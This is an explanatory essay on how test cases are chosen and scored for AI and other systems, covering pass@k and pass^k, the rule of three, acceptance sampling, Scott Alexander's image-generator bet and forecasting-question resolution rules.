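# Random and adversarial choice of test cases, and how to score a system that passes most of them

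## Testing a few cases out of infinitely many

Most claims about a machine, a computer program or an AI system cover far more situations than anyone could test, such as every question a user might type or every mixture of weather, road and traffic that a car might meet. The *case family* of a claim is the full set of situations it covers, and that set is often infinite. A tester tries fifty or five thousand of these cases and draws conclusions about the rest from the results. How much the tester can conclude depends on how the cases were chosen and on the *resolution rule*, the written rule that turns a mixed record of successes and failures into a pass or a fail, or into the settlement of a bet or a forecasting question. Engineers worked out much of the theory for factory inspection in the 1920s, and people who evaluate AI systems have since run into the same problems.

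### One app, three accuracy figures

Suppose a phone app looks at a photo and answers "dog" or "cat". Its case family is every photo of a dog or a cat that anyone might take. The *answer key* is the recorded correct answer, or the checking program, against which a tester scores a response. Here it is the name of the animal in the picture. In Wiesbrock (2026), *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, the app gets 95% of cats and 85% of dogs right, and its vendor has promised a customer in Germany that it will be right 90% of the time. The customer hires two testers to score the app on 1,000 photos each. One uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures 94%, while the other uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and measures 86%.

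Both testers counted correctly, but they left out the *usage distribution*, which is how often each kind of case occurs in the use one cares about. Germany has roughly four cats for every three dogs, so 1,000 randomly chosen pet photos would show about 571 cats and 429 dogs. The app would get 90.7% of them right, so the vendor narrowly kept its promise.

The *failure rate* of a system is the share of cases, weighted by a stated distribution, that it gets wrong. The app's failure rate is 9.3% on German pets, 6% on the cat-heavy test and 14% on the dog-heavy one, so the figure is incomplete without its distribution. Even with the right distribution, a failure rate can hide large differences between groups. Wiesbrock imagines a detector for people on railway tracks that must miss at most one person in 100 million. It misses light-skinned people once in 10 billion cases and dark-skinned people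 twice in 100 million. If the two groups are equally common, the average roughly meets the requirement, but dark-skinned people face twice the permitted risk. He proposes stating the requirement for each group separately, which amounts to making a separate claim about each smaller case family.

*Random sampling* means drawing test cases by chance from a stated distribution, without regard to whether the system will fail them. Dodge and Romig (1941), in *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables*, do this by numbering identical chips to match the pieces of product, mixing them thoroughly in a bowl, and drawing as many as the sample needs. Nobody can make a chip for every case in an infinite family, such as every future photo of a dog, so the tester needs a stand-in, such as the photos that users uploaded last month, or a model of the distribution. Wiesbrock uses a model. For example,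 if three pets in seven are dogs and a third of dogs are black, then one seventh of the test cases should be black dogs. Engineers commonly cover each combination of features about equally instead, with as many yellowish dogs as black ones. That is a sensible way to avoid overlooking a combination, but the resulting percentage doesn't apply to any real population of pets.

*Adversarial selection* means choosing test cases because the system fails them, or because the tester expects it to. For the app, these could be photos taken at dusk, or photos of flat-faced dogs or cats half hidden under a blanket. Choosing cases this way can find mistakes faster. If the app errs on one ordinary photo in 10,000, a random sampler will need 10,000 photos, on average, to find the first mistake, while someone who has noticed that the app is bad at dusk may need ten. Godara, Callaway and Mattar (2026), in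 *Adversarial construction as a potential solution to the experiment design problem*, report a similar advantage in psychology. They studied how people predict sequences of two symbols, where the space of possible tasks is too large to explore, and found that tasks built to provoke new kinds of behaviour did much better than randomly drawn ones. Their result comes from one fairly artificial task space, though the reasoning behind it seems general.

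Searching for failures also has a coverage problem. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter on adversarial testing of AI systems, compares fifty testers who spend an hour each across many types of attack with five experts who spend ten hours each on a single type. The fifty testers cover more types of attack, while the five experts produce harder cases, which can distinguish between two systems that are both quite robust. Testers can say what fraction of failure types they covered only if someone listed those types beforehand. In either design, the share of attempts that end in failure depends as much on the testers' choices as on the system. If the app gets 60 of 100 dusk photos wrong, its failure rate in ordinary use could still be 1% or 30%.

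### Can, usually, always

People who argue about what a system can do are often arguing about different claims. One person might claim that the app *can* recognise a black dog, another that it *usually* does, and a third that it *always* does.

A single success is enough for the "can" claim, provided luck is not a good explanation. Luck would be a good explanation here, because an app that guesses at random gets half of all photos right. One correct proof of a hard theorem is much better evidence, because hardly anyone finds a proof by luck. No number of failures refutes the claim, since a better photo, or another attempt at the same one, might still work. A long row of failures only makes this look less and less likely.

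A claim that a system always succeeds is false if the system fails even once, for example by labelling a black dog "cat". If the family of cases is infinite, no list of successes can prove the claim, because some cases will always be missing from the list. Only an argument that covers the whole family, such as a mathematical proof about a program, could prove it.

The "usually" claim is the one customers tend to care about, and it takes the most work to test. One success or failure can neither confirm nor refute it. "Usually" means "in most of the cases that come up", so the tester needs a usage distribution and cases drawn at random from it. The tester also needs a required success rate, because some people will accept 90% and others want 99.9%, and a stated tolerance for being wrong, because a random sample can mislead.

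So a counterexample refutes the "always" claim but not the other two. Wiesbrock gives the example of a well-known image classifier that mistook a panda for a gibbon. He argues that this mistake doesn't show the classifier is defective, and that its owners may be quite happy with it if it errs once in 10,000 images. He adds that counterexamples to such systems can apparently always be found. If that is right, the "always" claim is false for all of them, and another misclassified image is informative only to someone who believed that claim.

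The counterexample can still be useful for assessing the "usually" claim. It may point to a whole class of failures, such as every black dog on a dark sofa, and we then need to find out how much of ordinary use falls into that class. A failure found in a random sample also counts directly, as one failure in *n* draws. But we can't conclude that a system usually fails just because someone found a failure. People make the opposite mistake just as often, when they see one success in a demonstration video and conclude that the system does this sort of thing reliably.

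### Parts, repeats and cases

*Partial failure* can occur at three levels: a system may fail only some parts of a case, only some repeats of a case, or only some cases in a test.

A single test case can have several parts. In one task from *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark in which an AI agent plays a customer-service clerk for an online shop, a simulated customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items. If only one of these is possible, she will take whichever saves more money, and she wants to know both amounts. *τ-bench* scores the agent by multiplying two numbers, each of which is 0 or 1. The first is 1 if the shop's database ends up exactly as it should, with the bottle returned and nothing else changed. The second is 1 if the agent's messages contain all the required information, here the figures 54.04 and 41.64. An agent that makes the correct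 return but mentions only one of the amounts therefore scores zero. This is an *all-or-nothing rule*, under which a single failure means failing overall, applied here to the parts of one task. A *threshold rule* allows a stated number or share of failures, for example by requiring only three quarters of the parts to be correct.

Repeats matter because many systems can give different outputs for the same case. A language model picks its words partly by chance, so an agent built on one may complete the bottle task on one run and fail it on the next. Finally, cases are the different tasks or photos in the test, and the score at that level is the number of cases passed, such as 47 out of 50.

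The scoring rule used at each level can greatly change the reported score. Suppose a system gets each part of a task right with probability 0.95, every task has ten parts, and errors are independent. This is a simplification, since real errors often cluster. The system gets 95% of parts right, but it gets whole tasks right only about 60% of the time, since 0.95 to the tenth power is about 0.60. It gets the same task right three times in a row about 21% of the time.

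*Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for autonomous agents, has a scoring scheme that shows all three levels. Each attempt at a task earns a score for how much of it the agent got right, and the attempt passes if the score is at least 0.75. The benchmark reports the share of tasks that the agent passed at least once in *k* attempts, and the share that it passed every time. With the threshold at 0.70 or 0.80, the ranking of agents by the second measure stayed close to the original, with rank correlations of 0.89 and 0.93, where 1 would mean an identical order. At 0.90 the correlation fell to 0.74, so the choice of how much of a task an agent must get right affected which agents looked consistent across repeated attempts.

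Confusing checks within an attempt with separate attempts produces meaningless scores. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) demonstrates this with two made-up coding agents that each submit one program. The first program passes 4 of its 10 automated checks and the second passes 2 of 5, so both pass 40% of their checks, but neither program works. A faulty scoring script treats the checks as separate attempts at the task and estimates the chance that at least one of five attempts would succeed. It returns 97.6% for the first agent and 100% for the second.

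### At least once in *k* tries, or every time

Two measures with similar names deal with repeated attempts at a case. *pass@k* is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and *pass^k*, pronounced "pass hat k", is the chance that all *k* succeed. Programmers who test code-writing models were already using pass@k when Yao and colleagues proposed pass^k for jobs like customer service, where every customer needs a correct answer and it would not help them that another attempt would have worked.

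Let *p* be the chance that a single attempt at a given case succeeds, and suppose that attempts are independent. All *k* succeed with probability *p* × *p* × … × *p*, so

pass^k = *p*^*k*.

Each attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, so all of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. At least one succeeds in every other event, which gives

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

Pass@*k* and pass^*k* both equal *p* when *k* = 1, but they diverge quickly as *k* grows. With *p* = 0.9 and eight attempts, pass@8 is above 99.999% and pass^8 is 43%. Even a very small chance of success per try becomes a large chance of at least one success over enough tries. Stanford AIMS Lab calculates that an attack on an AI system with a 1% chance of success per try has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. One research team might report 1% and another 98% for the same attack.

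In practice *p* differs from case to case, and then one has to compute the measure for each case and average afterwards. Results in *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of multi-stage analytical tasks, show how much this matters. On one group of 48 tasks the language model GLM-5.3-Flash had a pass@3 of 0.542 and a pass^3 of 0.312. In whole tasks, it succeeded at least once on 26 and all three times on 15. That leaves 11 tasks on which it was inconsistent and 22 on which it never succeeded. Had every task been equally hard, a pass^3 of 0.312 would imply *p* of about 0.68 and hence a pass@3 of about 97%. The real figure is so much lower because the tasks are not alike: the model nearly always solves some and, as far as three attempts can show, cannot solve others. A plain average success rate would have blurred these together. (Testers estimate both measures by running each case several times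 and counting.)

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) usefully separates capability, measured by the average success rate, from reliability, measured by the share of tasks solved in every run. According to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), many evaluations report only the single-attempt success rate, and too often base it on one run, which is not enough to tell an erratic system from a steady one.

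These measures match the claims of the last section, pass@k with "can" and pass^k with "always", but only for repeats of the cases in the test. A system that solves fifty tasks eight times out of eight may still fail a fifty-first every time. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that a gap between pass@1 and pass@k reveals solutions that the system can produce but does not produce consistently. The paper also warns that pass@k neither predicts nor limits what the system might do after further training.

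### What a clean record is worth

Suppose the app is tested on 300 randomly drawn photos and gets them all right. Its failure rate is unlikely to be large, though it may not be zero, and a short derivation shows how large it could plausibly be.

Call the true failure rate *f*. One random photo comes out right with probability 1 − *f*, and *n* independent ones all come out right with probability (1 − *f*)^*n*. If *f* were high, a clean record would be a remarkable coincidence. Set the limit for remarkable at 5% and look for the *f* at which the coincidence is exactly that improbable:

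(1 − *f*)^*n* = 0.05.

Take logarithms of both sides: *n* ln(1 − *f*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.0. For small *f*, ln(1 − *f*) is close to −*f*. So *nf* ≈ 3, and

*f* ≈ 3/*n*.

For 300 photos, 3/*n* is 1%. Any app with a failure rate above 1% would have had less than a 5% chance of passing all 300, so statisticians call 3/*n* an upper 95% confidence limit. The limit is the highest failure rate that remains plausible after such a result, which doesn't mean that the actual rate is probably near 1%.

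*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons and credited it to the Canadian statistician Hanley, who had published it in 1983. Surgeons were reporting series of keyhole operations without any deaths or complications, and the article advised that a surgeon with none in *n* patients should still allow for a risk of up to 3/*n*. It restricted the formula to *n* above 30. For 30 patients without an event, the formula gives 10% and the exact limit is 9.5%; for 10 patients, the formula gives 30% and the exact limit is 26%.

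Under the rule, a lower failure rate takes more test cases to support. A tester needs 30,000 random cases without a failure to support a rate below one in 10,000, and three million for a detector that may miss only one in a million people on the tracks.

None of this holds for hand-picked cases, because the derivation multiplies 1 − *f* by itself *n* times, and 1 − *f* is the chance of success on a case drawn at random from the usage distribution. Suppose one pet photo in five is taken at night and the app gets every night photo wrong, so that *f* is 20%. A tester who picks 300 nice daylight photos may well record no failures. With 300 random draws, the probability of recording no failures would be about 1 in 10^29. The rule would put the failure rate below 1% for the tester's photos, but the true rate is 20%.

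If the tester had picked hard photos instead and the app still got all 300 right, most people would find this more impressive than 300 ordinary successes, and they may be right. But their confidence depends on judging that the chosen photos are at least as hard as ordinary ones in every respect that matters, and no formula turns this judgement into a percentage. A tester can reweight the results, but only if they know how much more often each kind of hard case appears in the test than in ordinary use. Random sampling can also fail in less obvious ways. Three hundred frames from one video of one cat are closer to one case than to 300. And if the developers adjusted the app until it got these particular photos right, the results no longer show how it would do on new ones.

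### How many failures to allow

Requiring no failures is one possible resolution rule, but often a poor one. Factories faced this choice early. *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, a page in the engineering handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the example of bullets in the Second World War. Testing every bullet would have left none to ship, but if none were tested, some might misfire in battle. The US military used a method from the Bell telephone system, where engineers had developed its central ideas in the 1920s.

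*A Method of Sampling Inspection* (Dodge and Romig, 1929) sets out the procedure. The inspector draws a random sample of *n* pieces from a batch, or "lot". If the number of defective pieces does not exceed an "acceptance number", which later writers label *c*, the lot passes. Otherwise the inspector checks every remaining piece. For example, lots might contain 1,000 pieces, of which 1% are normally defective, and the inspector might tolerate at most a 10% chance of passing a lot that is 5% defective. The plan that then requires the least inspection on average samples 130 pieces and allows up to three defective ones.

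The same arithmetic applies to an AI system, with cases in place of pieces and the case family in place of the lot. A system with failure rate *f* fails exactly *i* of *n* random cases with probability C(*n*, *i*) *f*^*i* (1 − *f*)^(*n*−*i*), where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose the *i* failed cases. The chance of a pass is the sum of these probabilities from *i* = 0 to *i* = *c*.

Suppose *n* = 50, and an app that fails on 2% of photos is good enough but one that fails on 10% is unacceptable. With *c* = 0, an app passes only if it has no failures in the 50 photos. The 2% app then passes with probability 0.98^50, or 36%, and the 10% app with probability 0.9^50, or 0.5%. With *c* = 2, the 2% app has a 36.4% chance of no failures, a 37.2% chance of one and an 18.6% chance of two, so it passes about 92% of the time. The 10% app passes 11% of the time.

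| True failure rate | Chance of passing, *n* = 50, *c* = 0 | Chance of passing, *n* = 50, *c* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95% | almost 100% |
| 2% | 36% | 92% |
| 5% | 8% | 54% |
| 10% | 0.5% | 11% |

Each column, drawn as a graph, is an "operating characteristic curve", which NIST's *What kinds of Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?* uses as its main tool for comparing such plans. A *false fail* is the rejection of a system that was good enough, and inspectors call its probability the producer's risk. A *false pass* is the acceptance of a system that was not good enough, and its probability is the consumer's risk. With no failures allowed, the good app is rejected 64% of the time and the bad one is accepted 0.5% of the time. Allowing two failures cuts false fails to 8% but raises false passes to 11%. If the sample stays at fifty photos, every change in *c* that lowers one risk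 raises the other. Which risk is more important to reduce depends on how much harm each mistake does, and that will differ between a pet app and a detector on a railway line.

A zero-failure rule is a strict test of a "usually" claim, and even good systems can fail it. It does not establish the "always" claim, because the table shows that an app that gets one photo in fifty wrong still passes more than a third of the time.

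Testing more cases can lower one risk without raising the other. Dodge and Romig tabulated this in 1941 for lots of 1,000 pieces, holding the chance of passing a 3% defective lot at 10%. A sample of 75 with no defects allowed wrongly rejected 28.7% of lots from a normal production line, where 0.45% of pieces were defective. A sample of 170 with two defects allowed rejected 4.2%. A sample of 325 with six allowed rejected almost none, but required checking about a third of every lot. The 170-piece plan needed the least inspection overall, because every remaining piece in a rejected lot had to be inspected.

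That last step is impossible when the case family is infinite, because nobody can inspect all the remaining cases. Often the system is tested again instead, so the resolution rule must limit the number of retests. If the app with a 2% error rate is allowed three fresh sets of fifty photos and needs only one set without errors, its chance of passing rises from 36% to 74%, by the pass@k formula.

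## The 2022 bet on image generators: five prompts, ten tries each

Retries can decide the outcome of a bet, as they can in a factory inspection. In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander bet Vitor, a commenter on his blog, $100 that within three years an AI image generator would correctly depict at least three of five odd scenes, with ten tries at each. Alexander announced in 2025, in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, that he had won, and Vitor conceded. By then people had argued for three years about whether particular pictures counted, and afterward they argued about what the win proved.

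### The terms

DALL-E 2, an image generator from OpenAI, had just come out. It made attractive pictures but was bad at *compositionality*, the ability to understand or build a whole out of its parts. For a picture, this means giving each object the right properties and the right relation to the others. Alexander had asked for a red sphere on a blue cube, with a yellow pyramid to the right and a green table underneath. The pictures contained most of the shapes and colours, but in the wrong combinations.

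He guessed that a slightly better language model would solve most of these problems, perhaps within months. Vitor thought the problems showed that such systems lack an internal model of the world, and that truly solving them might be "AI-complete", meaning about as hard as building a machine with general human-level intelligence.

Alexander explained in *My Bet* that he expected image generators to improve as language models had. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of language models, had published lists of simple questions that such models got wrong. Alexander gave a newer version of GPT-3 nine questions that GPT-2 had failed, and it got between five and seven right, depending on how strictly the answers were graded. He also gave it six questions that the original GPT-3 had failed, and scored it four and a half out of six.

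The two agreed to take the best image generator available on 1 June 2025 and have it make ten pictures of each of these scenes:

- in stained glass, a woman in a library, with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth;
- in oils, "a man in a factory looking at a cat wearing a top hat";
- as digital art, a child crossing a desert on a llama that has a bell on its tail;
- as a 3D render, an astronaut in space who holds a fox, with lipstick on the fox;
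- as pixel art, a farmer who stands in a cathedral and holds a red basketball.

Alexander would win if, for at least three of the five prompts, at least one of the ten pictures had the scene "correct in every particular". If he and Vitor disagreed, Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, would decide.

This resolution rule treats partial failure differently at each level. A picture must get every detail right, so a llama without its bell fails. A prompt passes if even one of its ten pictures is correct, and two of the five prompts can fail without losing the bet. The terms also let Alexander choose the model, but they don't specify whether he had to choose it before seeing its pictures.

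### Bells, lipstick and the colour of a ball

After three months, Alexander thought he had won. In *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, he gave DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion 0 out of 5 each, and Google's Parti and Imagen 2 and 3. Parti got a third scene right on its eleventh picture, one more than the bet allowed. Imagen passed, in his view, on the cat, the llama and the basketball. Google had blocked Imagen from drawing people, so he had replaced them with robots, and he accepted the robot in the basketball picture as a farmer partly because it wore a little hat. He had been stricter with DALL-E 2, whose farmer stood in front of the cathedral instead of inside it. He later wrote that both sides had agreed to the robots, which Vitor disputes.

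Many readers objected. Surge AI, a company that supplies human raters to AI developers, then asked ten of its raters to judge Imagen's pictures. Nine accepted the best cat. They split five to five on the best llama, because some thought the round thing at its rear was a globe rather than a bell, and some weren't sure whether it was attached to the llama or in the robot's hand. Nobody found lipstick on the fox or recognised a farmer, and most of the basketballs looked more orange than red. Surge AI counted one clear success. The llama could have been a second, but the terms of the bet didn't cover a tie between raters.

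Before that vote, Surge AI had shown raters the pictures without the prompts and asked them to guess the prompts. This was a sensible precaution, because people who know what a picture should contain are more likely to find it there. In the published answers, one person said the llama's bell was around its neck and another said it hung from its snout. Guessing the prompt is a stricter test than the bet, since people leave things out when they describe a picture. None of the guesses for the cat prompt mentioned a factory, even though that prompt was the clear success.

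In a direct comparison, twenty raters preferred Imagen on three of the prompts and DALL-E 2 on the other two. Alexander's scores of 3 and 0 suggest a much bigger gap. Pass-or-fail scoring can exaggerate a difference when many pictures are nearly right. Alexander accepted the raters' verdict and let the bet run.

In January 2024, the head of Surge AI repeated the exercise with newer generators, using ten pictures per prompt from each generator and five raters (Chen, 2024, *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet*). Midjourney got none of its fifty pictures right. DALL-E 3 got nine of ten cats and two of ten farmers right but failed on the other thirty pictures, so it passed two of the five prompts. It came close on the fox prompt. In one picture the fox wore lipstick but floated in front of the astronaut. In another the astronaut held the fox, but people who hadn't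 seen the prompt thought what might have been lipstick looked like a tongue or a cherry. A single picture with both details right would have met the terms of the bet. The farmer only just passed, because even the red balls "could have been more obviously red".

On the forecasting site Metaculus, 85 forecasters predicted whether a model would satisfy Chen by the end of 2023 (*In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality*, 2022). The question shows a community forecast of 90% for yes, but the answer was no. Alexander mentions 62% on prediction markets, and some furious comments about Chen. The forecasters had to predict how closely Chen would check details such as the bells and lipstick, as well as how good the generators would become.

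In December 2024 someone posted results from Imagen 3, and Alexander scored them 3 out of 5. The bell was finally on the tail, but the raven picture wasn't stained glass and the fox still had no lipstick. Another person who tried Imagen 3 around that time accepted the fox and gave a score of 4. Alexander could not reach Chen for a ruling, so he waited for the deadline.

On 1 June 2025 GPT-4o, the OpenAI model then behind ChatGPT's pictures, got all five scenes right, each at the first attempt. Gwern agreed that Alexander had won. Gwern was also willing to call the ball red, because the whole picture had a yellow tint. In 2022 raters had marked balls down for looking orange. The ball's colour didn't affect the bet, since the other four pictures were more than enough to win it.

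| Scene | Imagen, 2022, judged by Alexander | Imagen, 2022, judged by Surge AI | DALL-E 3, 2024, judged by Chen | Imagen 3, 2024, judged by Alexander | GPT-4o, 2025, judged by Alexander and Gwern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raven with key | fail | fail | fail | fail | pass |
| Cat in top hat | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Llama with bell | pass | split 5–5 | fail | pass | pass |
| Fox in lipstick | fail | fail | fail | fail | pass |
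| Farmer with red ball | pass | fail | pass | pass | pass |
| Score | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

The first two columns are for the same generator, yet the gap between them is as large as many model upgrades would produce. The cat prompt passes in every column, although it is ambiguous. The man could be the one in the hat, but most raters assumed it was the cat.

### What ten tries do to the odds

Suppose that a generator gets one picture in ten right, that this rate is the same for all five prompts, and that the pictures are independent of one another. By the pass@k formula, its chance of at least one correct picture in ten is

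*q* = 1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65.

It wins the bet if it passes three, four or five prompts. There are ten ways to choose which three it passes and five ways to choose which four, so its chance of winning is

10*q*^3(1 − *q*)^2 + 5*q*^4(1 − *q*) + *q*^5 ≈ 0.336 + 0.314 + 0.117 ≈ 0.77.

A generator that is wrong nine times out of ten would therefore win about 77% of the time. If the terms had required all five scenes on the first try, its chance of winning would have been 0.1^5, or 1 in 100,000.

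| Pictures right | Chance of passing one prompt in ten tries | Chance of winning the bet | Chance of all five at the first try |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 0.8% | 1 in 10 billion |
| 5% | 40% | 32% | 1 in 3.2 million |
| 10% | 65% | 77% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 20% | 89% | 99% | 1 in 3,125 |
| 90% | almost 100% | almost 100% | 59% |

A generator has an even chance of winning the bet if it gets 6.7% of pictures right, or one in fifteen. It would need to get 87% right under the strict rule. On these assumptions, Vitor was betting that the best generator of 2025 would still fail on more than fourteen pictures out of fifteen, which is a much bolder prediction than that image generators would still make mistakes.

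But the assumption of equal difficulty is clearly wrong. DALL-E 3 got 11 of Chen's 50 pictures right, or 22%. If every prompt had been equally hard, a generator with that success rate would have won more than 99% of the time. It lost because nine of its eleven successes were on the cat prompt, and further successes on a prompt it had already passed didn't count. The assumption that tries are independent is doubtful too, since a generator that misreads a prompt may misread it the same way ten times.

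Ten pictures are also too few to show that a generator cannot draw something. As with the surgeon's ten patients, zero successes in ten tries is compatible with a true success rate of up to 26%. Luck could also have lowered DALL-E 3's score. If its true success rate on the farmer was 20%, it had an 11% chance of producing no acceptable farmer in ten tries, and would then have scored 1 out of 5.

GPT-4o needed only one try per scene, so its result doesn't depend on the bet's leniency in allowing ten. A generator with an average success rate below 55% on these five prompts would have had less than a 5% chance of getting all five right on the first try. This holds even if the prompts differ in difficulty, because for a given average, passing all five is most likely when the success rates are equal. The result is therefore much stronger than the bet required, at least as evidence about these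 five scenes.

### Marcus's objection

In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus agreed that Alexander had won the bet but objected to the first sentence of the victory post, which described the bet as being about whether AI would "master image compositionality". Marcus called this a motte-and-bailey argument, in which someone proves a modest claim and then acts as if they had proved a much bolder one. Alexander had been more careful in 2022, when he wrote that he was not claiming full mastery for Imagen.

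Part of the objection concerns leakage, where test cases end up in a model's training data. The five prompts had been public for three years, so a developer who wanted to pass could have made a few thousand captioned pictures of animals in lipstick and trained a model on them. Leakage can also be accidental, because developers collect much of their training data from the web, where pages about the bet show pictures next to the prompts and explain what is wrong with the pictures. Either way, a model could learn the five scenes without getting any better at the rest of the family.

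Marcus had raised this worry in *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, before the bet was a month old. He noted that nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the company had added his examples to its training data, because the data was secret. He argued that it mattered more whether the general kinds of failure persisted, and he thought they did. He conceded that the chance of a correct answer to any given question had gone up, at least between GPT-2 and GPT-3. Alexander quoted that passage back at him in *somewhat contra marcus on ai scaling*.

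Leakage of the prompts may have helped with a detail such as the lipstick, but it seems unlikely to explain the whole improvement. Google announced Imagen in May 2022, before the bet existed, so the published list probably did not contribute to its success with the cat. DALL-E 3 failed all thirty of its attempts at three of the scenes a year and a half after the list became public, so publication did not quickly make the prompts easy. Marcus himself reports that GPT-4o correctly drew a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top, which is about as complicated as the scenes in the bet. Alexander has told readers that the models did about as well on other prompts of the same difficulty, though he gave no counts. In 2022 he had guarded against the same problem with GPT-3 by pairing each of Marcus's old questions with a similar new one.

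Marcus also looked for new failures. He asked GPT-4o for five characters on a stage, from left to right: a person with one arm, a dog with five legs, a three-headed bear, a child with a donkey in its arms, and a doctor holding a bicycle that has no wheels. It failed four times in a row. In the first picture, the man had both arms, the bear had two heads, and the bicycle had one wheel. Marcus says he found half a dozen clear failures like this in less than an hour.

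These failures refute the claim that GPT-4o always combines parts correctly. Alexander had supplied a counterexample himself. He asked for a fox in lipstick reading a newspaper with a headline about the bet, with a red basketball under its arm and a raven on its shoulder holding a key. GPT-4o did not get it quite right. He compares this to a person who can't keep all of a long instruction in mind after hearing it once, and he expects the problem to go away when models can plan a picture, draw part of it and check it against the prompt. He admits that he can't prove this.

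Arithmetic gives his view some support. The cat prompt contains about six details (the style, the setting, the man, the cat, the hat and the direction of the man's gaze), and Marcus's stage prompt contains about twelve. If a generator gets each detail right 95% of the time, independently, it will draw the cat scene correctly 74% of the time and the stage 54% of the time. A longer prompt can therefore produce many more failures without requiring any ability the generator lacks. But independent errors can't fully explain the failures if the same kind of detail keeps going wrong, and Marcus reports that most of the failures he found involved parts and wholes.

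Marcus's prompt would have been easier to pass under the rules of the bet than in his own test. A generator that draws his stage correctly one time in ten has a 66% chance of failing four times in a row, but a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. Four failures are compatible with a true success rate as high as 53% on that prompt. Marcus also doesn't say how many prompts he tried or how many of them succeeded, so we can't turn "half a dozen in an hour" into a failure rate, for his own prompts or for anyone else's. In their earlier test of DALL-E 2, he and his collaborator Ernest Davis published all 14 of their trials.

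The time spent searching may be informative, though. If a competent person needs minutes to find a failure in one model and weeks to find one in the next, the second is probably more robust, provided the searcher is equally skilled and tries equally hard both times. Marcus seems to have something like this in mind. He predicts that such failures will still be easy to find at the end of 2027, the same date as in his separate bet with Miles Brundage. His examples come from a mid-2025 generator, so they are weak evidence about what later ones can draw.

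Chen still expected Alexander to win by 2025, but also questioned how well the bet measured image understanding and pointed out that the five prompts weren't very detailed.

### What fresh prompts would have added

Alexander and Vitor picked five scenes by hand, and Marcus picked his because he expected failures. We can't estimate from either set how often GPT-4o gets this kind of scene right, so we can't test the claim that it "usually" does. That would require defining the family of scenes and drawing from it at random.

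They could have done this with a template that combines one of ten styles with one each of twenty settings, twenty people, twenty animals, and twenty things for the animal to wear or carry. That gives 1.6 million prompts. On the day of the test, with the model already chosen, a computer would draw a hundred of them at random, and the generator would make one picture for each. If 80 were correct, the success rate across all 1.6 million would probably be between 71% and 87%. Developers could train for the drawn prompts only by training on the whole template, and a model that had learned 1.6 million combinations would have learned much of what the bet was meant to test.

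Fresh prompts would also have let the bettors measure leakage. One reader suggested to Alexander that bettors write ten prompts of equal difficulty, let a computer pick five to publish, and leave the other five with Gwern. A model that does much better on the published half has probably been exposed to it. Ten prompts would be too few, though. Suppose the model passes all five published prompts and only two of the sealed ones. If those seven passes had fallen at random among the ten prompts, they would include all five published ones about one time in twelve, so even this large gap would be only moderate evidence of leakage. Fifty prompts in each half would be much better.

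Most prompts drawn at random may be easy. The scenes in the bet were hard because they were unusual. Pictures of people in lipstick are far more common than pictures of foxes in lipstick, and basketballs are usually orange. If a recipe mostly produced men in hats and dogs on leads, a generator could score well by ignoring the grammar of the prompt and drawing whatever was most typical. The bettors could have avoided this by making the recipe adversarial, for example by allowing only scenes in which the less likely character wears the hat, and then drawing at random from those. The resulting percentage would apply to scenes that reverse the usual roles, not to the pictures people ordinarily ask for. It also wouldn't cover other unusual scenes, such as five-legged dogs, unless someone had thought to include them in the recipe.

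None of this would have settled whether the ball was red. The bettors needed a better answer key, such as a list of yes-or-no questions for each scene, written before anyone saw a picture (Is there a bell? Is it on the tail? Would you call the ball red?). They also needed a fixed number of raters and a rule for ties. Surge AI's ten raters split evenly over a llama, and without a rule for ties, Imagen's 2022 score could be either 1 or 2.

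## Forecasting questions about "any task" a person can do

The image bet specified its five scenes in advance. Other forecasters have written questions about a whole family of cases, such as every simple task that most people can do. Someone then has to settle these questions without testing every case.

### A task that no model can do

Manifold is a website where people trade predictions with play money. In the question *Will there be any simple text-based task that most humans can solve*, they bet on whether the best language models will still fail at such a task at the end of 2026. A task counts if most literate people aged 12 to 70 could probably do it with pen and paper after an hour's training with an expert. It must not require education beyond primary school, specific knowledge such as today's date, or human senses. The models get the best prompt anyone can find, but no outside tools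 such as a code interpreter or the internet.

The market resolves YES if, by the end of 2026, we know of at least one task that most humans can solve and no model can. It resolves NO when it becomes clear that at least one model released in 2026 can solve "any task that most humans can solve". Here "any" has to mean "every". Traders gave YES a 66% chance in July 2025, and Manifold showed 64% that September. Both forecasts came before the release of any model that could count towards NO.

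These two outcomes leave a gap. Suppose there are only two models and two tasks:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | solves | fails |
| Model B | fails | solves |

YES means that there is some task no model solves, and NO means that a single model solves every task. Both are wrong if there are two tasks and two models, and each model solves only one task, a different one from the other model. The opposite of YES is a much weaker condition than NO, because it requires only that each task be solved by some model, possibly a different one each time.

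The gap can be large. Suppose traders propose 100 tasks, and each of three leading models has a 2% chance of failing any given task, independently of the others. The chance that there is at least one task that all three fail is below 0.1%, so YES is nearly impossible. The chance that at least one model solves all 100 is about 35%. The remaining 65% or so is the chance of an outcome that the rule doesn't cover. If the three models always failed the same tasks, there would be no gap, and YES would have an 87% chance. Real models are probably in between, since developers train them in similar ways on similar text.

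The phrases "we know" and "it becomes clear" widen the gap. A task nobody has thought of cannot produce a YES. But NO is an "always" claim about an unlimited family of tasks, so in practice it would have to mean that people had looked for a while and the market's creator, who trades as Benx, had decided they wouldn't find anything.

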